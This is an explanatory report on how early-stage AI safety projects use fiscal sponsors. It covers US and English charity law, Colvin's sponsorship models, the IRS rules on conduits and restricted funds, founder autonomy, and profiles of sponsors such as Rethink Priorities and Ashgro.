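# Fiscal sponsorship and incubation of early-stage AI safety projects

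## What is a fiscal sponsor, and why do AI safety projects use one?

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. The project can be a research group, a training course or, sometimes, a single researcher. In the most common arrangement, the sponsor receives the project's grants, employs its staff, pays its bills and is legally responsible for it. In return, the sponsor keeps a percentage of the money, called the sponsor fee. US charities have done this for decades in fields such as conservation and the performing arts. The practice is now common in AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

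Suppose a foundation offers three researchers in California, London and Prague $300,000 to spend a year testing whether language models hide what they can do. The researchers have no company, charity or university to receive the money and issue employment contracts. They can either set up a charity or find an existing one to host the project.

### The path of a grant

Projects that want a sponsor should look for one early. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), which organises grant recommendations for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, accepts applications from independent researchers only if they already have an agreement with a sponsor. Once the funder approves the grant, it pays the sponsor and names the project as the grant's purpose. Charities recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund usually receive the money within about 20 business days, though checks by a donor's fund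 can add one to three months.

The sponsor enters the grant in its books under the project's name and deducts its fee. According to Convergence Analysis, a US research charity that also hosts a few outside teams, the sponsor then holds the money, provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose. The Californian would probably go on the sponsor's payroll. The other two would work as employees or contractors, depending on local law. When the team needs computing time, it sends the sponsor the invoice. The *FAQs* of Ashgro, a US charity that sponsors AI safety projects, describe an online portal where project leads can check how much money they have left. The researchers pay ordinary income tax on their salaries, because the sponsor's tax exemption does not extend to them.

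The $300,000 is restricted funding, which means that the donor gave it for a stated purpose and the sponsor may lawfully spend it only on that purpose. A charity may spend unrestricted funds on any of its purposes, including its own rent and accountants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists both kinds. The Center for AI Safety, an independent charity, was to receive $289,000 for "general support". Ashgro was to receive $200,000 for general support of AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, so Ashgro may not spend the grant on another project.

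*Fiscal Sponsorship* (2014), a white paper by Trust for Conservation Innovation, which was itself a sponsor, warns against two common misunderstandings, that the sponsor is a conduit that merely passes money along and that it is the project's "fiscal agent". An agent acts on someone else's behalf, but in sponsorship the project acts on behalf of the sponsor, because the sponsor is legally responsible.

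The lawyer Greg Colvin sorted fiscal sponsorship into six lettered models, two of which cover most cases. In Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which owns its assets, employs its staff and is liable for what the project does. In Model C, or the pre-approved grant, the project is a separate legal entity or person, and the sponsor raises money for it and passes that money on as grants. The project reports on its spending, keeps the rights to what it creates and bears nearly all of the liability. Model A suits the three researchers better because they have no entity and want someone to employ them.

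### Why funders want a public charity

US charities that are exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code are either public charities, which have broad public support, or private foundations, which are usually funded by one person, family or company. This matters to a team looking for money because private foundations and donor-advised funds can easily fund public charities but have difficulty funding almost anyone else.

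For private foundations, the difficulty is mostly paperwork. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats a foundation's grant to an organisation as a taxable expenditure unless the recipient is a public charity or the foundation exercises "expenditure responsibility". According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must then make all reasonable efforts to see that the grant is spent solely on its purpose, obtain full reports from the recipient and report in detail to the IRS. Skilled accountants have templates for this, according to Foley & Lardner's *Can a Private Foundation Make Grants to Organizations Other Than Public Charities?*, so a willing foundation can manage it. A small foundation may not think a single year's grant is worth the trouble.

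Donor-advised funds face a stricter limit. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction, and later advises the charity where to send it. Under the *Donor Advised Funds* subchapter of the United States Code (2023), the charity owes a 20% tax on any payment from the account to an individual, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the payment owes 5%, up to $10,000. If the $300,000 went from such an account straight to one of the researchers, the charity would owe $60,000 and a manager who knowingly agreed would owe $10,000. The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* interprets the provision as a ban on paying individuals for any purpose. A payment to an ordinary public charity is exempt from the tax.

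Even if a project is run by a charity abroad, a donor-advised fund that wants to support it must either determine in good faith that the charity is equivalent to a US one or exercise expenditure responsibility, according to the Council on Foundations. With a US sponsor, the funder makes an ordinary domestic grant, and the sponsor handles paying people in London and Prague.

### What a new charity must do first

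To found a US charity, the three would incorporate in a state, appoint a board that is legally responsible for the organisation, and get a tax number. They would open a bank account, set up bookkeeping and payroll, and in many states register before asking the public for donations. They would then apply to the IRS on Form 1023, a long form covering the charity's purpose, its board and officers, and how it pays people. They would have to file the annual tax return even while the application was pending.

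Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn't recognized name change?* cites an IRS page that, as of 26 January 2026, reported that the agency issued 80% of its decisions on Form 1023 within 191 days, a little over six months. Applications filed after 8 September 2025 had not yet reached a reviewer. Waits have been much longer in the past, and the Trust for Conservation Innovation wrote in 2014 that many applicants waited up to 16 months just for the IRS to assign someone to their case. There is little reason to expect a quick improvement. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Common Tax-Exempt Organizations Issues and Opportunities to Resolve Them* (2026), published on 6 December, blames funding cuts, staff reductions and turnover for the agency's poor service to nonprofits over the past two years.

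Very small groups can get tax-exempt status faster by filing the short Form 1023-EZ. The IRS decides 80% of these applications within 22 days, or within 120 days if the case needs further review. But a group may use the form only if it expects gross receipts of no more than $50,000 a year over the next three years, according to *Applying for Federal Income Tax Exemption* by the accounting firm Schneider Downs. A group with one part-time researcher might stay under that limit, but a group paying three salaries will not.

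Groups that need the long form can ask for faster treatment. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* lists a pending grant as a compelling reason if losing it would harm the organisation's ability to continue operating, but the agency grants only some of these requests. A charity that applies within 27 months of incorporating can usually have its exemption backdated to its formation. Backdating is of limited help with a grant, because the funder has to decide before the letter arrives. Foley & Lardner note that a foundation may be "spooked" by a missing letter, since the IRS could still refuse the exemption.

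Setting up a new charity is a poor fit for a one-year grant. If the researchers start on the day they are offered the grant, they could spend half the year waiting for the IRS determination letter. They could start while the funder is still deciding, since a main grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months, which is long enough for most IRS applications, but they would then be setting up a charity without knowing whether they will get the grant.

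### Incubators, contractors, employers of record and personal grants

Fiscal sponsorship is different from incubation, which is help in starting a new organisation, though people often confuse the two. An incubator may offer training, advice, an introduction to a co-founder or initial funding, and leave the founders to sort out the legal form themselves. The *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a list of resources for people starting AI safety organisations, lists incubators and fiscal sponsors separately. An incubator may itself need a sponsor. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $74,000 for Catalyze Impact, which incubates AI safety organisations, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. Some services combine sponsorship and incubation. SparkWell, for example, is a sponsor that hosts projects temporarily while they test ideas and prepare for independence.

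An operations contractor sells bookkeeping, recruitment or compliance services to an organisation that already exists. Unlike a fiscal sponsor, it does not own its client's money and cannot lend the client charitable status. According to a comment under *Announcing SparkWell*, a project would go to the contractor Impact Ops if it already had an entity or had decided to launch one. One provider can offer both services. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, offers fiscal sponsorship together with finance, recruitment and operational support through its *Special Projects* programme.

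An employer of record is a company that formally employs a person in a country where the organisation directing the work has no legal presence. It issues the contract, runs payroll and withholds taxes, and the organisation reimburses it and pays a fee. A US sponsor might hire such a company to employ the researcher in Prague. The researchers would still need a sponsor, because the company does not receive the grant as a charity or answer to the donor for how the team spends it.

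Finally, a funder may pay a researcher directly. This avoids the sponsor's fee and spending rules, and it can be the easiest option for one person with a modest stipend, but the recipient has to handle tax and insurance alone. Donor-advised funds cannot pay individuals directly, and a private foundation generally needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure before it can give them research grants. If a grant for three people goes to one of them, that person has to pay the other two and may owe tax on their shares.

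### Why AI safety projects so often choose it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list gives some idea of how common fiscal sponsorship is. About 35 of its 88 entries, not counting university groups, name a receiving organisation other than the applicant. Ashgro appears in eight, and Convergence Analysis is the recipient for Modeling Cooperation, one of the outside teams it hosts. Not all of the 35 are necessarily sponsored, since some are programmes of a larger organisation and at least one may be a charity listed under its legal name, but the share is large even with a generous allowance for such cases.

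AI safety projects use fiscal sponsors partly because their grants are often small and short. Manifund, a platform that lets chosen individuals give away a budget, counts 331 grants totalling $5.1 million in *Where regrantors give*, an average of about $15,000. A board, a payroll system and an annual tax return are a lot of administration for a grant of that size. Many projects are also experiments that may end within months, and a sponsored project can end without anyone having to dissolve a corporation. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, lists being "temporary, or potentially temporary" among the signs that a project is a good fit.

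AI safety projects often have international teams. Ashgro works with projects in most countries. In a testimonial on Ashgro's own home page, the coordinator of AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about the field, credits it with helping to "figure out how to pay a global team". Any group with staff in several tax systems faces this problem.

Funders' rules also lead projects to use sponsors. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund was new and planned to give out $1 million to $2 million, a project that wanted money had to belong to a charity, start one or find a sponsor. The fund estimated that it would give out $20 million to $40 million in 2026, and independent researchers still need a sponsor before they apply.

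### Beginnings in Oxford

The best-known early example is the Centre for Effective Altruism. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and that supplied much of AI safety's early funding and staff. Giving What We Can, a community of people who give to effective charities, began in Oxford in 2009, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, followed in 2011. Both wanted paid staff and needed a charity to employ them. According to the Centre's *Our history*, it was founded in 2011 as an umbrella organisation for the two. Its founders expected it to be a legal entity with no public presence.

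The Centre for Effective Altruism soon grew beyond its first two projects. In 2012 Giving What We Can incubated The Life You Can Save, and 80,000 Hours incubated Animal Charity Evaluators; both later became separate organisations. In 2018 the Centre began providing operational support to the new Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. Two years later it placed Giving What We Can and the grantmaker EA Funds under independent leadership but kept running their operations, so a project could have its own leaders and still depend on the Centre from day to day.

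By then the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" meant both the umbrella charity and one of its teams, which ran conferences and supported local groups. The umbrella charity renamed itself the Effective Ventures Foundation in September 2022, two months before its donor FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt. Effective Ventures did not go bankrupt, but it later settled with the FTX estate and then chose to close, so its projects had to find new legal homes.

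## Who owns the money and who decides in a sponsored project?

Most projects at Effective Ventures were not separate legal entities. Their leaders ran them day to day, but the charity owned the money and employed the staff, as is usual under Model A.

The term "fiscal sponsorship" appears in neither the US tax code nor Treasury regulations, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The rules come from IRS rulings, IRS letters to individual taxpayers and lawyers' conventions. The main convention is the set of models in Gregory Colvin's *Fiscal Sponsorship: Six Ways To Do It Right* (1993), published when some charities were thinking of giving up the practice because of articles warning them against acting as "fiscal agents".

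### Colvin's models

Under Model A, the sponsor takes the project in-house. Colvin writes that once the sponsor adopts the project, it belongs completely to the sponsor, even if the founders brought the idea. The sponsor pays suppliers directly, even if the project has its own bank account, and owns whatever the project buys or creates, including laptops and copyrights. A founder who writes a grant application is speaking for the sponsor, so promises in the application may bind the sponsor.

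Model C involves two grants, one from the funder to the sponsor and another, which people often overlook, from the sponsor to the project. Colvin recommends arranging the sponsor's grant to the project first. The team sends the sponsor a written request describing a specific piece of work. The sponsor checks that the work is charitable and fits its own purposes, its board approves the project, and the two sides sign a grant agreement. Fundraising begins only after that, and funders are told in writing that the sponsor keeps control of the money. The sponsor records each donation as its own income and pays it out as a grant, and the team reports on its spending and progress.

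According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship*, anyone raising money for the project should act as the sponsor's authorised agent and ask for gifts to the sponsor's charitable purpose. If the team's own company asks for gifts to itself, the donors are in effect giving to the company.

In Model L, which came later, the sponsor sets up a limited liability company (LLC) and runs the project inside it as the only owner. An LLC's owners normally do not have to pay its debts. Steven Chiodini and Colvin (2011), in *The Use of LLCs in Fiscal Sponsorship*, give the example of teachers who want a community foundation to sponsor summer camps for disadvantaged children. The foundation fears a ruinous lawsuit if a child is hurt, and the teachers cannot afford the insurance they would need as Model C grantees. With an LLC, the camp's liabilities belong to the company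 under state law, but the camp counts as part of the foundation for federal tax purposes. The teachers can serve as the LLC's managers, and the foundation can appoint and remove them. Chiodini and Colvin advise the foundation not to manage the camp itself, because doing so might make it liable.

When that article appeared, donors could not deduct gifts made directly to such an LLC. Under IRS Notice 2012-52, a gift to the LLC now counts as a gift to the charity that owns it (Nixon Peabody, *Utilizing disregarded entity status for nonprofits forming new entities*, 2025). Running a company still costs money, and Chiodini and Colvin thought Model L might be impractical for small projects without much funding.

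The other models are less useful to a new AI safety team:

- Under Model B, the sponsor owns the project but hires an independent contractor to carry it out, which suits a single commissioned piece of work.
- Under Model D, the sponsor holds a "group exemption" and can extend 501(c)(3) status to separate organisations under its supervision, as the Catholic Church does. The IRS ended a moratorium on new applications in January 2026, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026).
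- Under Model E, the project forms its own charity and qualifies as a public charity through its tie to the sponsor. Colvin and his co-author Stephanie Petit dropped it from their third edition, summarised in *The Models*, because Congress had tightened the rules in 2006, and put Model L in its place.
- Under Model F, the project has its own tax exemption and gets help with administration below cost.

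The table compares Models A, C and L. It draws mainly on Chiodini and Colvin, with an update for the change in how gifts to an LLC are treated.

| | Model A | Model C | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of funds | Sponsor | Sponsor until it pays the grant, then the project | The LLC for money given to it; the sponsor for money it has not yet passed on |
| Employer | Sponsor | The project | The LLC |
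| Holder of intellectual property | Sponsor | Usually the project | The LLC, and so indirectly the sponsor |
| Bearer of liability | Sponsor | The project; the sponsor answers for choosing, paying and monitoring it | The LLC |
| Filer of tax returns | Sponsor | The project files its own; the sponsor reports the grants | Sponsor, though the LLC may have to file payroll, state and local returns |

A research team should look closely at the line on intellectual property. If the three researchers from the earlier example build a test suite for language models under Model A, the sponsor owns the code, and the researchers need its permission to take the code to a new employer or a start-up. Under Model C, the researchers would normally own the code.

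### Why the sponsor must keep discretion and control

A US donor can deduct a gift to a charity but cannot deduct a gift to three researchers or their company. According to Colvin, if a donor gives to a charity but earmarks the gift for someone else, the IRS treats the charity as a mere conduit and the gift as going directly to the final recipient. If that recipient is not a charity, the donor gets no deduction. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the "Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026"* (2026) cites a 1943 case that applied the same principle, in which the Tax Court refused a deduction for payments earmarked for one particular child.

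The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) set out how a charity can raise money for someone else's project without becoming a conduit. It concerned an American charity, "X corporation", that collected donations for research projects at a foreign charity. X's board reviewed each project before raising money for it. X could withdraw its approval at any time and spend the money on other charitable purposes, and it required the recipients to account for what they spent. It also refused any gift that the donor required it to pass on to the foreign charity. The IRS allowed donors to deduct their gifts because X had "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use".

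Colvin, in *Fiscal sponsorship models and how they evolved* (2022), traces the ruling to lawyers for the United Jewish Appeal, who negotiated with the IRS for years over money for schools in Israel. He considers it the only really solid IRS precedent for Model C. However, the recipient in that ruling was like a US charity except that it was foreign, while a sponsored research team may be an ordinary company or a single person.

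The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) allows a charity to give money to recipients that have no tax exemption without endangering its own exemption, if it limits the payments to specific projects that further its own purposes, keeps control and discretion over the use of the funds, and keeps records showing that the money served those purposes. This ruling protects the sponsor's exemption but refers to the 1966 ruling for the donor's deduction, so a Model C sponsor has to satisfy both rulings.

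If a sponsor fails these tests, it can lose its tax exemption and its donors can lose their deductions. A private foundation that thought it was funding a public charity may find that it should have exercised expenditure responsibility. In *Determination Letter 201539032* (2015), the IRS revoked the exemption of a charity that had no written applications, progress reports, financial reports or procedures for recovering misspent money. Donors could no longer deduct gifts to it, and it had to file corporate income tax returns. The forms that project leaders often find tiresome are the sponsor's evidence that it decided where the money went.

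Model A carries less of this risk because the sponsor's own staff spend the money. Colvin calls it the model least exposed to an IRS challenge.

Congress may soon put the conduit rule into statute. The Ways and Means Committee approved H.R. 9721 by 23 votes to 15 in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means Committee* (2026). Under the bill, a charity that acted as an improper conduit would owe 20% of the amount it passed on, and a further 100% if it did not correct the transfer. A manager who knowingly agreed to the transfer would owe 5%, up to $10,000. Sponsors would also have to report each sponsored project, including its activities, the money involved and the person managing the project for the sponsor. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, the bill would apply to tax years beginning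 after 2027.

Sponsors' lawyers object to the bill's drafting. Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721* (2026) points out that one of its definitions covers a charity that receives money on behalf of another person, which describes a fiscal agent and not a properly run sponsor. The other definition seems to cover Model A and probably misses Model C. If so, the heaviest reporting would fall on Model A, where the sponsor is least likely to be a conduit. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Separately, the Treasury intends to add questions to the annual return about who operates a project and who controls its money, according to Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026).

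### Donors' restrictions bind the sponsor

The sponsor's board could take money raised for one project and spend it on any other charitable purpose. A foundation that gave $300,000 for tests of language models would be unhappy to see it spent on a conference. Colvin acknowledges "a certain contradiction" between federal tax law, which emphasises the sponsor's freedom to decide, and state charitable trust law, which holds the sponsor to what it told its donors. The state attorney general, who enforces charitable trusts, may stop a sponsor from moving the money to another project.

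Colvin offers two solutions. One is for the sponsor to make no commitment to the project, and to say in its appeals and in the grant agreement that it may withdraw its support and spend the money on something else. That satisfies the IRS, but few funders or researchers would like it. The other is a restricted fund. The sponsor exercises its discretion at the start, when its board approves the project, and then commits the money to the project's purpose. It keeps the right to withhold the money or demand it back if the team does not perform, and to pay someone else to finish the work. Colvin thinks this should satisfy the IRS, the funder and the attorney general. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, an association of US sponsors, adopts the restricted fund in its *Guidelines for Pre-Approved Grant Relationship Fiscal Sponsorship*.

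The sponsor can therefore choose fairly freely who does the work, but it has very little freedom to change the work's purpose. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent* applies the same reasoning to Model A. Donors usually restrict their gifts to a project's purpose and very rarely to the people who run it, so a sponsor can replace those people without telling the donor, as any charity can replace its programme staff.

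Whether money is restricted to a project depends on what the sponsor and the project told the donor. If they made no commitment, listing the money under the project's name in the sponsor's accounts may not protect it. A project should make sure the grant letter states the money's purpose, and that wording may also matter if the sponsor becomes insolvent.

### How much autonomy do founders have?

Sponsors often promise founders considerable independence. In a call for 2024 projects, Rethink Priorities wrote that founders would "maintain autonomy and decision-making authority" while it provided operational support and "fiduciary oversight". At the time, its projects included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI development.

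By contrast, the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship*, which cover Model A, call the sponsor's board the "ultimate governing body" of every sponsored project. They recommend that the written agreement give the sponsor full legal discretion and control over the project, its staff and its activities, and that the sponsor approve and sign every contract and lease. The guidelines have no legal force, but they follow the law closely on control.

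Both descriptions can be accurate, because the sponsor's board has the legal authority and delegates much of it to the project's leaders. The same guidelines ask sponsors to balance delegating full responsibility for the programme with meeting their own legal duties. A founder may choose the research questions, pick the staff and set the budget for years without interference. But the board can take a decision back, for example if a planned publication would break the law or a new hire has a conflict of interest.

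A contract can make the delegation firmer. Nonprofit Law Blog says that the other party to a Model A agreement may have the right to enforce it, end it and move the project elsewhere. But the agreement cannot require the sponsor to keep employing people when the sponsor believes this would be against its own best interests, because that would give the employees a prohibited private benefit. A donor cannot impose that condition either. A Model A project has no legal existence of its own, so its director or an advisory committee usually signs the agreement. Colvin learned the importance of having a separate signatory from a dispute that began in 1992, when the Florida Audubon Society argued in court that its project, the Save the Manatee Club, had no legal ability to leave.

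The promise of autonomy thus fairly describes how a good sponsor behaves, but it doesn't give founders the right to make the final decision. Founders who want that right need their own organisation, either as a Model C grantee or as an independent charity. Even a Model C grantee controls only its own affairs, and the sponsor can stop paying if the team breaks the grant agreement.

### Spending an interpretability grant on a policy campaign

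Suppose a Model A project has a $200,000 grant "for research on the interpretability of large language models", meaning how the models work internally. Halfway through the year, a state legislature takes up a bill that would require developers to have their models audited. The director wants to spend $60,000 of the grant campaigning for it.

The director alone cannot approve a change in the purpose of the money. Delegated authority covers decisions about how to do the research, such as whether to hire another engineer or rent more computing power.

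The sponsor cannot approve the campaign spending alone either, even if its board likes the bill. The IRS rulings require the sponsor to control the money, but they do not release the sponsor from its promise to the funder. Charitable trust law and the grant contract both forbid the spending because the campaign is not interpretability research.

The funder therefore has to agree. Under the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which almost every state has adopted, a donor can release or change a restriction by consenting in writing. Without that consent, the sponsor would have to ask a court to change the restriction, and the court would probably refuse. Courts change a charitable purpose when it has become impossible, impracticable or wasteful, but the team can still do interpretability research.

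If the funder is a private foundation, it may be unable to consent. The IRS's *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations* (1999) explains that section 4945 of the tax code taxes foundations to discourage them from legislative and political activities. A foundation that earmarked $60,000 for lobbying on a particular bill would risk the tax. It could more safely agree to a neutral report on how audits might use interpretability tools.

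Once the funder has agreed, the sponsor must still approve the campaign and be satisfied that it serves the sponsor's charitable purposes. The project's lobbying is legally the sponsor's and counts towards the sponsor's lobbying limit, which all its projects share. If the director wanted to support a candidate for the legislature, nobody could approve it, because 501(c)(3) organisations may not take part in election campaigns.

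Under Model C, the money might already be in the bank account of the director's own company, but the company would still need the funder's and the sponsor's consent to spend it on the campaign. The sponsor's board approved a specific interpretability project, and Rev. Rul. 68-489 protects the sponsor only if it limits its payments to specific charitable projects. If the company spent the money on the campaign without their consent, the sponsor could demand it back under a properly drafted grant agreement.

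A grant for the project's general support would be easier to use. If the project's written purpose included policy work, the director would need the sponsor's approval for the campaign but would not have to ask the funder to change the terms. Otherwise, it would be simplest to leave the interpretability grant unchanged and raise separate money for the campaign.

### What the agreement should cover

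Many of these questions are easier to settle before the first grant arrives. Stanford Law School's Organizations and Transactions Clinic publishes sample Model A agreements, one for a project run by a committee and one for a project with a single manager. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' guidelines and Colvin's synopsis suggest what an AI safety project should look for in four areas.

- Purpose. The agreement should describe the project's charitable purpose and record that the sponsor's board has approved it. A team that may move from technical research into training or policy should say so at the start, since a narrow purpose will limit what it can do with general support. Under Model C, the description has to be specific enough for the sponsor to check the spending against it.
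- Authority. The parties should write down which decisions the project's leader can make alone, up to what sum, and which need the sponsor's signature. They should also say who can replace the leader, how advisory committee members join and leave, and what happens when the leader and the sponsor disagree. The sponsor will keep the final say under Model A, but it can agree to give reasons and to consult the committee first.
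- Restricted funds. The sponsor should promise to account for the project's money separately and to spend it only on the project's purpose, apart from the agreed fee and any other charges it has disclosed. Some sponsors reserve a "variance power" to redirect money in certain circumstances, and the agreement should say when they may use it. A Model C agreement also needs terms for withholding grants and recovering misspent money.
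- Intellectual property. Under Model A, the sponsor normally holds copyrights, contact lists and similar assets for the purpose of the project. For an AI safety team, the list should include code, datasets, trained models and the project's domain name. Researchers who bring earlier work with them should record that they own it, and the parties should agree who may release results under an open licence.

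The agreement should also say how the project can leave and what it can take with it.

### Projects under English charity law

English law has no special category for sponsorship and no counterpart to Colvin's models. A project inside an English charity is one of the charity's activities. The Charities Act 2011 defines charity trustees as the people who have general control and management of a charity's administration. The trustees are responsible for every project, however independent its leaders seem. They can delegate work to staff and committees within the limits of the charity's governing document, but they remain responsible for it. For a project's staff, the result is much like Model A.

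Restricted funds work in a similar way. When a donor gives money for a particular purpose, the trustees hold it on trust for that purpose, and spending it on something else is a breach of trust for which they may be personally liable. In the interpretability example, English trustees would have to change the restriction lawfully before funding the campaign, and be satisfied that the campaign furthered the charity's purposes. An English charity may campaign for a change in the law on that basis, but it may not support a political party.

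The closest English equivalent to Model C is an ordinary grant to an organisation that is not a charity. The trustees must make sure that the recipient uses the money only for purposes that their own charity could pursue, so, like an American sponsor, they need a grant agreement and reports. Unlike the United States, England does not divide charities into public charities and private foundations, so an English foundation does not need a sponsor to avoid expenditure responsibility. UK donors get tax relief mainly through Gift Aid, which applies to gifts to charities, and the tax authority can withdraw relief from a charity that spends money on non-charitable purposes. A charity that sends money abroad must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses it for charitable purposes.

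A project with donors and staff in both England and the United States may need a charity in each country. Effective Ventures had one in each, and a project that used both had to answer to two separate boards of trustees.

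## Which sponsors take AI safety projects, and what do they do for them?

At least eight organisations offered fiscal sponsorship to AI safety projects in 2026. The *Founder Toolkit* on AISafety.com listed seven of them on 24 March: Rethink Priorities, Ashgro, SparkWell, Players Philanthropy Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the AI Alignment Foundation and a newcomer, Beacon. The eighth is Convergence Analysis. According to *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, the list began with a suggestion from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme, who kept sending prospective founders the same links.

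Some of these sponsors do little beyond receiving grants, paying people and filing returns. Others also recruit staff, arrange visas and coach founders. Sponsors also differ in whom they accept and how much their own income depends on AI safety donors.

### Rethink Priorities' Special Projects programme

Rethink Priorities offers the widest range of services of the eight sponsors, and it can employ people directly in both the United States and the United Kingdom. It began in 2018 as a research charity. By 2022 it had grown from 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50, and it considered its operations department one of its main strengths. That year it created a separate three-person team, Special Projects, to support new projects the way the operations department supported Rethink Priorities' own researchers.

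Rethink Priorities described two tracks when it announced the programme's launch. On the internal track, it incubates projects its own staff want to see happen. When the incubation period ends, each project either closes or becomes an independent organisation. On the external track, people outside Rethink Priorities bring their own projects, continue to lead them and pay a fee for sponsorship.

Few of the first projects had much to do with AI. The team was incubating a retreat on AI strategy, a platform for evaluating research, a survey project on how to promote effective giving, a career service for professionals, and Condor Camp, which had just held its first retreat for 13 Brazilian university students. The only sponsored project on the launch list was Epoch, which was already studying how the size of machine learning models had changed over time. Rethink Priorities said it was especially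 interested in "longtermist megaprojects", very large efforts to protect the long-term future, such as refuges to help civilisation survive a catastrophe.

By 2025 AI had become the programme's main subject. Apollo Research had joined Epoch in the programme, and both have since left. Truthful AI moved there from another sponsor. It studies deception in language models and how narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely. The Vista Institute for AI Policy brings lawyers and policy specialists together. The Centre for AI Security and Access works on how to spread AI technology to poorer regions without weakening its safeguards. The Global Challenges Project runs student workshops on the dangers of AI and biotechnology. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute works on forecasting, and Consultants for Impact works on careers.

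For 2026, Rethink Priorities planned to take on new sponsored projects with a primary focus on AI risk, and to issue another call for proposals. It also planned a new AI Strategy team, which would look for gaps in the field and help others start work on them. A founder with an AI safety project therefore had a better chance of sponsorship than one with, say, a plan for refuges.

### From the first form to a working team

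Projects apply to the programme through an online form that takes five to ten minutes. In *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Rethink Priorities set a deadline of 6 January 2025 and promised to contact applicants about the next stage by 10 January. Applicants needed to have or expect funding, and their work had to fit Rethink Priorities' mission.

*How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship*, written by a member of the Special Projects team, explains that the legal arrangement is Model A. Rethink Priorities must therefore do in its own name anything the project cannot do itself.

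If the three researchers in California, London and Prague join the programme while they are still raising their $300,000, they write the grant application themselves. The Special Projects team coordinates and reviews it but will not speak to funders for them. If the foundation approves the grant, Rethink Priorities receives the money and helps the researchers manage a budget. It can also process individual donations made through the project's website.

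Rethink Priorities also signs agreements with suppliers, pays invoices and reimburses the researchers for purchases. It handles tax and legal compliance and looks into questions that may be unfamiliar to a new team, such as which rules apply to a prize competition.

Rethink Priorities could employ the Californian through its US entity and the Londoner through its UK entity. It would use an employer of record for the researcher in Prague. If the team wanted a fourth member, Special Projects could write the job advert and interview questions and run the hiring round. It would then handle payroll and benefits, and could train the new hire's manager.

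A foreign researcher who wants to work in London or San Francisco usually needs an employer to support the visa application, and a group that isn't a legal entity cannot do this. Rethink Priorities can act as the employer in both the UK and the US, although it does not guarantee a visa. Because the field recruits internationally, this may be the hardest part of the service to replace. Owain Evans, the director of Truthful AI, credits the programme with maintaining his visa.

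The team also organises events: it finds the venue and accommodation, books catering and audiovisual equipment, registers guests and helps with the agenda. Its other services include newsletters, website copy and business plans. Few projects will need all of this. Rethink Priorities sets its fee according to each project's needs and complexity, and charges more than most of its competitors.

### What the programme's figures mean

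By the end of 2025, Special Projects had supported 15 projects and spent $19.7 million on their direct costs. That is an average of $1.3 million per project, though the projects were as different as a one-off retreat and a research laboratory. About a third of the spending was probably in 2024, for which Rethink Priorities forecast $6.45 million across seven projects.

The programme had also onboarded 114 project staff and recruited 42 of them itself. It had completed 16 hiring rounds, with three more under way, and made 32 successful visa applications. Its 20 in-person events had drawn 500 people, an average of 25 each. Special Projects had five staff of its own at that point, one more than in 2024. Fees from the projects cover the programme's costs.

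Rethink Priorities also counts 195 expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship. The 15 and the 195 are counts of different things, so their ratio, just under 8%, is not an acceptance rate.

An expression of interest is a short form, and people can send one before their project is ready for sponsorship. Some people who sent one may have had no funding, found another sponsor or dropped the idea. Rethink Priorities invites people to send updated forms, so the same project may appear twice. Forms that arrived late in 2025 may not have been answered by the end of the year.

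The 15 supported projects probably include some that never applied. Rethink Priorities' announcements between 2022 and 2025 name 13 projects, five of which were on the internal track when the programme launched. If the 15 excluded those five, they would have to include seven projects that no announcement mentions. Calculating the acceptance rate would require the number of offers and the number of complete applications from outside projects, and Rethink Priorities gives neither. The published numbers do show that far more people ask about sponsorship than a team of five could serve.

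### Ashgro

Ashgro takes only AI safety projects. It generally uses Model A, and the project lead becomes an Ashgro employee. Its examples of good candidates are an independent technical researcher who has received a grant and the leader of a new five-person organisation doing AI policy research. Projects should get their money mainly from grants and donations. Policy research is acceptable within the usual limits on a charity's lobbying and campaigning.

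Ashgro's service is narrower than Rethink Priorities'. A 2025 Ashgro job advert describes it as accounting, human resources, managing grants and expenses, and the use of Ashgro's charitable status. The advert does not mention recruiting for projects or organising their events. The new employee would work through a queue of requests, starting with very basic tasks, some of which would remain part of the job because the team was small.

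Ashgro's revenue grew from $75,031 in 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, which draws on the charity's annual tax returns (Form 990). Ashgro spent $2.7 million in 2024, five times as much as in 2023, and ended the year with $3.4 million in assets.

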